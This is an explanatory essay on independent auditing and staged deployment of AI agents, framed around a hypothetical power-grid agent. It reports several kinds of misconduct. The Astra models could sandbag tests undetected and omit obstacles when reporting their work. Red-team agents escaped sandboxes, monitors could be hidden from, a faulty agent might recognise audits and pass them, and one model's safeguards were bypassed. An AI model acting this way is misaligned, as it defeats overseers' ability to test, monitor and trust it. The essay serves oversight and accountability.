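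A non-profit has less to lose by displeasing a developer. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the companies do supply it with access and free tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and charge for the use of a model. A developer that disliked a report could choose not to invite METR back.

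A government institute does not need fees or donations, and it may have classified knowledge about weapons that no private body can obtain. It can also demand access if the law gives it the power. But ministers can change its priorities, and it may struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Brundage and colleagues favour a sector of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility.

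The grid operator would do best to divide the work. It could hire the engineering firm to check the interlock and seek evidence about hidden aims in the underlying model from non-profits or a government institute. The developer's own tests would be most useful for spotting changes quickly.

### AI Assurance Levels

An audit based on a company's records can deserve much more trust than one based on the company's summary, even if both reach the same favourable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

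| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, but they cannot fully rule out deception | No |
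| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to expose deception | Nothing that could hide a materially significant deception | No |

Suppose the vendor gave auditors a safer model than the one it delivered to the grid. An auditor at AAL-1 would probably have to accept the vendor's word that the two were the same. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to check this independently, perhaps using tamper-proof records of which model ran on which computers. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot audits to make the two highest levels practical. Until then, they recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

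Recent exercises give a rough idea of how long such work takes. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI. METR spent eleven weeks on a single question at Anthropic, and Apollo Research plans to spend four months at OpenAI. No team could rule out deliberate deception by its host in that time, because the methods do not yet exist.

The grid operator should ask about an audit's scope as well as its level. An AAL-1 audit might find no fault with the agent but leave out the developer's security, and someone who stole the model could study it for ways to make the agent open breakers.

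### When a finding expires

An audit, like a role description, goes out of date when the model or its use changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can happen within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it published that view 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's finding may be entirely right about the July models, but it does not establish whether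 the newer ones are safe.

For the grid agent, the audit should name the version of the model, its permissions, the number of regional copies and the version of the interlock's software. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking some things more often than others. The operator could order an examination of the vendor's management every year and a new review after every update or serious incident. A program could confirm daily that the model in service is the one the auditors examined. These checks cost money, but without them the operator might rely for years on a finding about software it no longer runs.

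### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

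A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms for the other three.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
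|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Team and length | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; researchers whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
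| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

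All three agreements let the evaluators tell the public how redactions affected their work. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. These disclosures let readers distinguish a team that looked and found nothing from one that was denied access.

Under its agreement, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. This is a serious gap because some of the greatest dangers arise before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will read them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

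METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only for that run. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the grid operator should not treat Goodfire as an independent judge of models it is helping to correct.

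Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR also works without a fee. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR's team uses Anthropic's offices, laptops and models, so it is hard to see how any embedded evaluator could be fully independent operationally.

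### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. But Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

In October, METR suggested that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee who studies the same questions. OpenAI's terms fall well short of this. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects to the narrow scopes. She says that only two of the four groups seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches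 Apollo's team, the team must inform the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee who is worried about a model may hesitate to speak at all.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI controls who may join some of the teams. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but both points are based on published terms. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

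OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can ask to speak to more employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming information they learn informally. The company presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessment. Mowshowitz reads the Accord as requiring less than Altman demanded. Transluce also expects broader and deeper access in early 2027.

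Some of OpenAI's restrictions are reasonable. Any company would screen outsiders for security risks before giving them access to its source code. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often allow this so that criminals do not learn of a weakness before it is fixed. But the pledge was for employee-level access, which the first phase does not provide. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and hopes it will lead to what Altman promised.

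### What access revealed at Anthropic

The best test so far of what deep access can achieve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. The answer affects how long anyone has to prepare safeguards for the next generation of models. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

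METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An outsider would have had trouble discovering this, because the most recent models had not been released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, an argument that doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included.

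METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, and that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold by mid-July. The public statement may have been accurate, but someone who read only that statement would have been less worried than someone who also read the private version.

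METR was open about the uncertainty in its estimate. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Safety teams would have a year to prepare for what used to be about 16 months of progress at the lower figure, or three years of progress at the higher one.

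The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

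The least reliable evidence came from informal polls and interviews, in which employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR had warned in May that such surveys are hard to calibrate. Even if the employees were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because some of the work is waiting for experiments to finish.

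METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which depended on redacted evidence. It complained that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give rivals a road map. Publishing them could therefore worsen the risk that METR is worried about.

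McCandlish has a point, because a rival that learned how to double its pace might well do so. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything about how a company speeds up research, and Anthropic made the decision itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. A second independent team could read the full report, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and publish its verdict on the redactions without revealing the details. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator would be a better second reader than the board, because the board shares the company's commercial interests.

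Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study's November report, whereas the agreement for METR's new embedded team limits redactions to narrow categories. The categories reported so far do not obviously cover research methods that would help a rival. The team's first major report should show how strictly Anthropic interprets the categories.

Redactions need not be this extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

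### When the audited company pays

Free evaluations depend on donors. If audits become routine, developers will probably pay for most of them, which can create the kind of conflict of interest seen in financial auditing. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

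Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees were one cause, because a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. The agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market.

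Letting a vendor choose among auditors causes harm even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the grid agent has a dangerous flaw and each of five auditors has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The flaw gets through 20% of the time if the vendor has to accept the first auditor's verdict, but 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the vendor can try all five and show the operator only a favourable report. The operator should therefore ask for every audit the vendor has commissioned, including unfinished ones.

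Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for friendly auditors. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They urge research into other ways of paying auditors, such as a common pool to which all developers contribute, with an independent body assigning the auditors. A developer then couldn't reward a friendly auditor or drop a strict one.

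Good experimental evidence for this approach comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

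AI auditing could copy the pool and the random assignment fairly easily, though developers would keep some influence if they controlled the size of the pool. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody can reliably measure a model's hidden aims the way a second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney. One substitute would be to give auditors models with planted flaws, as Anthropic did in its blind audit, and publish how many each auditor found.

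Accreditation would help buyers avoid unqualified auditors, but it would not protect them from qualified ones with a reason to be lenient. Andersen's accountants were licensed, and US regulators had officially recognised the large rating agencies.

After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This addresses leniency more directly, because an auditor who gives in to one client risks losing all its clients. The threat is credible only if other auditors can take over the work. If only five organisations can audit a frontier developer, excluding one removes a fifth of the country's capacity, so the oversight body may be reluctant to do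 it.

### How few checkers there are

The supply of checkers is small. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says they will have as much to read as the employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks host whole teams with decades of established practice. Six people can still answer a narrow question well, as METR did with even fewer, but they cannot be expected to notice everything wrong with a company.

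Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. There was too much to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

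Computing costs add to the problem. According to ITPro, OpenAI's researchers use about $600 of AI tokens a day each, and some use more than $7,000. Over four months, or about 85 working days, a team of six would spend around $300,000 at the lower rate and about $3.6 million at the higher one. A non-profit would struggle to raise the larger sum for every assessment, which is why evaluators accept free tokens from the companies they examine. A common pool could pay for computing as well as salaries and remove that dependence.

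Six companies signed the White House Accord. Placing two independent teams of six in each would take 72 people who do not work for a developer and who understand frontier models well enough to find what the developers missed. Waiting periods for former employees protect independence but shrink this group, because many people with the right experience have recently left one of the companies.

A national grid operator is unlikely to get its own evaluators inside the company that built the model. Ten operators that want the same agent could instead split the cost of one assessment equally and choose the assessor themselves. The vendor would also find it harder to refuse access to ten customers than to one.

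## Approving, limiting or refusing the wider role

The grid operator now has a safety case, test results and outside assessments of the switching agent. It can approve the agent for the whole role, approve it for part of the role, refuse it, or pay for more evidence. The best choice depends on how much harm a faulty agent could do and how often assessors would fail to spot one.

### What an audit is worth

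Suppose the operator is deciding about the next five years, in which the agent would bring $1 billion in benefits. All the figures for the grid are illustrative. Engineers think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a dangerous fault. A faulty agent would have a 40% chance of causing a $50 billion national blackout within the five years, an expected loss of $20 billion. For simplicity, assume that a sound agent never causes a blackout and that a faulty one brings the same benefits.

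If the operator approves the agent without an audit, the expected loss is 10% of $20 billion, or $2 billion. That exceeds the benefit by $1 billion. Refusing the agent has a net value of zero, because the grid runs as before.

An audit costs $50 million. It catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. If the operator approves the agent only if it passes, there are three possible outcomes:

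- The agent is sound and passes (81%). It earns $1 billion, which adds $810 million to the expected value.
- The agent is faulty and passes (2%). Its average result is a loss of $19 billion, which subtracts $380 million.
- The agent fails (17%), and the operator neither gains nor loses.

After the cost of the audit, this policy is worth $380 million.

| Choice | Chance of fielding a faulty agent | Chance that the agent blacks out the country | Expected value |
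|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without an audit | 10% | 4% | −$1 billion |
| Refuse | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Approve only after a pass | 2% | 0.8% | $380 million |
| Approve only after a pass, if faulty agents pass 95% of the time | 9.5% | 3.8% | −$1.05 billion |

Whether assurance reduces risk depends on what would have happened without it. If an operator would have bought the agent anyway, an audit cuts the chance of fielding a faulty one from 10% to 2%. If it would otherwise have kept its human controllers, the audit raises that chance from zero to 2%, though the operator may have good reason to take on the new risk.

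The agent can also exceed the regulator's limit of one blackout in 10,000 years even when the expected value is positive. An agent that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being faulty, which gives it about a 1% chance of causing a blackout within five years. That is a rate of roughly one blackout in 520 years, or 19 times the limit.

The operator's shareholders would gain more by skipping the audit, even though the country needs it, if they keep the whole benefit and can lose no more than the company's $2 billion of assets. Approval without an audit would then be worth about $920 million to them, compared with about $760 million for approval only after a pass.

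The audit must also catch at least 60% of faulty agents to be worth commissioning. If faulty agents can recognise the audit and pass it 95% of the time, approval becomes a losing choice. A pass would count slightly against an agent, because sound agents pass only 90% of the time. In that case, the operator should refuse the agent or look for evidence that the agent cannot influence by behaving well.

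A larger possible loss can also make refusal the better choice. With the original audit, approval after a pass is no longer worthwhile if the average blackout costs more than about $98 billion. If one blackout in 100 led to a wider collapse costing $10 trillion, the average cost would be about $150 billion, and the operator should refuse.

If the possible loss has no upper limit, no finite benefit can justify any added chance of it. Some people regard human extinction as such a loss. The argument is hard to apply literally, because refusing a system may also leave some chance of an unlimited loss. The decision-maker would then have to choose whichever option made that loss less likely, even if the difference were one in a trillion and the sacrifice enormous. For the grid, limiting the damage that the agent can do is more useful, because it gives the calculation a finite worst case.

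### When another test is worth the delay

If the agent has passed its audit, approving it immediately is worth about $520 million on average. A second audit with the same cost and accuracy would raise this to about $740 million if the two teams' mistakes were independent. Waiting costs at most $17 million a month in lost benefits, so the second audit would be worth a delay of about a year.

A third audit would lower the expected value by about $67 million, even if it took no time. An agent that has passed two audits has only about a 0.5% chance of being faulty, so a third audit would catch very few faulty agents while rejecting one sound agent in ten. But passing a third audit would reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.12%, which would bring the risk of a blackout just inside the regulator's limit. An operator that has to meet the limit therefore needs three audits, even though stopping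 after two gives the highest expected value.

These gains largely disappear if the audits share a weakness. An agent that recognises the first team's simulator will probably recognise the second team's if both teams bought their simulators from the same supplier. A test is also a waste of money if no result would change the decision, for example because a minister has already announced the launch date.

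In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades to develop. He thinks that holding AI back until then, or leaving it without rules in the meantime, is neither appealing nor realistic. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early, such as capability thresholds, and revise them as they learn.

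This approach works best when people can recover from early mistakes. An operator can recover from discovering that its rule for reviewing the agent's advice was too lax, but a national blackout would be an unacceptable way to learn the same about its rule for unsupervised switching. It therefore makes sense to give the agent more freedom gradually and to do most of the learning while errors still do little harm.

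### Widening the role in stages

In a staged deployment, the operator widens the agent's permissions in steps, each depending on evidence from the last. The table shows how this might work on the grid, with the interlock in place throughout.

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | Monitoring | Reason to step back | How dependence can develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A passed audit; good results in simulated storms | Engineers compare the agent's proposals with what controllers did | A dangerous proposal that nobody can explain | Controllers stop making their own plans |
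| Action with approval | A year of sound advice, including a storm season | Supervisors plant bad proposals to see whether controllers reject them | Controllers approve more than one planted proposal in 100 | Controllers approve by habit |
| Limited independent action, on lines that each serve a small area | A year of sound proposals; failed attempts by specialists to bypass the interlock | Staff review blocked commands and a random sample of the others | One dangerous command gets past the interlock, or it blocks more than ten in a year | The operator cuts its night shifts |
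| Full independence | Two years of limited action across all regions; successful drills with the agent switched off | Staff continue these reviews and hold unannounced drills | Controllers fail a drill, or the vendor changes the model | Experienced controllers leave; hospitals plan on faster repairs |

Evidence is easiest to gather at the advice stage. At one million proposals a year, the agent would make enough in under four months to support a claim that no more than one command in 100,000 is dangerous. But only about six storms would occur in that time, so the table specifies a full year.

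Approval by a person can quickly become a formality. With the agent's work spread across twelve regions, each regional controller receives about one proposal every six minutes. In a storm, a proposal may arrive every few seconds. Even in calm weather, someone who has approved 10,000 good proposals may stop reading them closely. The operator can plant errors to measure how closely controllers are reading, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

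Once the agent acts alone, the operator cannot just wait for a blackout to learn whether it is faulty. A faulty agent has a 40% chance of causing a blackout over five years, or about 10% a year, so it would probably get through its first year without one. A year without a blackout would only lower the chance that the agent is faulty from 2.4% to 2.2%. Near misses are more useful evidence, because a faulty agent may send dozens of dangerous commands to the interlock before one gets through.

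Limited early use helped OpenAI find problems with one of its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a small group of staff used a model built for long tasks, and it failed in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now also requires its Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation and go through a period of restricted internal use before more of its staff can use them as coding agents.

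Withdrawing a system becomes harder as people come to rely on it. Suppose that keeping enough controllers to run the grid by hand costs $30 million a year, or $150 million over the five years. Suppose also that near misses would expose a faulty agent within a year, and that the controllers could then take over. If the agent has passed one audit, being able to withdraw it after a year would prevent about $360 million in expected blackout damage. That is more than twice what the controllers cost, but they may look idle in every year that nothing goes wrong. The operator should therefore commit to paying for them when it approves the agent, before anyone is looking for savings.

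### How Waymo widened its service

California has already put driverless taxis through a process like this. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, received its permit to test without a driver in October 2018. Nearly five years later, in August 2023, the commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

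By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a claim about deaths would require 275 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance Waymo's cars had driven. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so Waymo could produce evidence about them sooner.

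A good average can hide particular weaknesses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. That month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road to wait for confirmation from remote staff, who had too many requests to answer at once, and the company suspended its service in the city. Twelve copies of the grid agent could overwhelm their human controllers in the same way during a storm.

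California also showed that it could reverse an approval. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. About three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and suspended its driverless permits, though passengers could still take other taxis.

The grid operator would learn less from each stage than California did. A taxi's crashes on one street are a reasonable guide to its crashes on the next, and each crash does limited damage. But a perfect record on small local lines is little guide to how the agent would handle a failure spreading between regions. The operator therefore has to rely more on simulation and the interlock than on past service when deciding whether to give the agent full independence, and may reasonably decide never to do so.

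### GPT-6 Astra: a limited release

Companies that develop frontier models face similar choices, and several became public in 2026. OpenAI made its decisions under a policy it wrote itself, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

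On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra and would slow development until the required safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 newer ones. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

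This is strong evidence of what Astra can do, but the evidence that OpenAI could release it safely was weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model itself, so other safeguards would have to stop those. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

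OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This shows that Astra can deceive testers, but not that it does so uninstructed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

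OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with some abilities restricted. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for such work. The grid operator's rule that a person must confirm switching near nuclear power stations likewise restricts the most dangerous part of a role and allows the rest. Restricting who can use Astra's cyber skills reduces misuse but does not stop the model from using them on its own initiative. OpenAI relies on alignment training and on monitors that can halt a task to prevent that.

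### Claude Fable 5: a suspension by government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern (Willison, 2026).

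According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

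If so, the method gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the suspension looks like a false refusal, meaning it blocked a use that was safe enough. But the account comes from the company that lost access to its customers, and the comparisons came after the order. A short suspension can be sensible while testers find out how serious a flaw is. This one did harm because it also cut off people using the models to defend computer systems.

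Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

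The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. The method Amazon reported would presumably score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given officials a reason to ask for Anthropic's comparison before acting.

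### OpenAI's training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also stopped work on unreleased models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first wanted to use smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

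The same document sets a rule for stopping. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good reversal condition because staff pause when they are unsure. The grid agent would need a faster rule, since a cascade of failing lines can be over within a minute.

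In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from some of its sandboxes. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

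OpenAI itself judged the repairs good enough. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

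In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. The decision was costly for a company in close competition with Anthropic, so it is better evidence of restraint than a written policy.

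Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She added that development inside the company has to be safe too. A lower bar for internal use would do little to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The alignment results in its system card, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were mostly similar to those of the original GPT-6 Astra. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitoring. GPT-6.2 may have been clearly better than GPT-6.1,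 or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. Outsiders could tell which only if they had both models' scores and a pass mark that OpenAI had fixed before testing either.

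## When assurance work adds to the risk

The grid operator commissions audits and tests to keep a dangerous agent off the network. This work can make the country less safe if people trust a weak result, take greater risks with a system because it is safer, or cause damage during a test.

### When people read a weak check as a strong one

An audit that finds no faults can add to the risk if it makes people less careful with the agent. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the agent sends ten dangerous commands a year to the interlock, which misses one in 100,000. After a short audit finds no faults, the operator updates the interlock's network map less often, and it then misses one in 20,000. The agent is no more dangerous than before, but the country can now expect a blackout every 2,000 years instead of every 10,000.

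Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the kind of evidence the check produces cannot support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but it can add to the risk if a decision-maker treats it as settled and drops some other protection.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl sees this danger in proposals for governments to license private verifiers of AI. Under one proposal, developers that pass would gain some protection from lawsuits. A lenient verdict would then also weaken their fear of being sued, which is a second reason to take care. Scholl cites the failure of credit ratings before 2008, when the agencies had little to fear because penalties came years after they collected their fees. But private checking can work, as the trial with pollution auditors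 in Gujarat showed.

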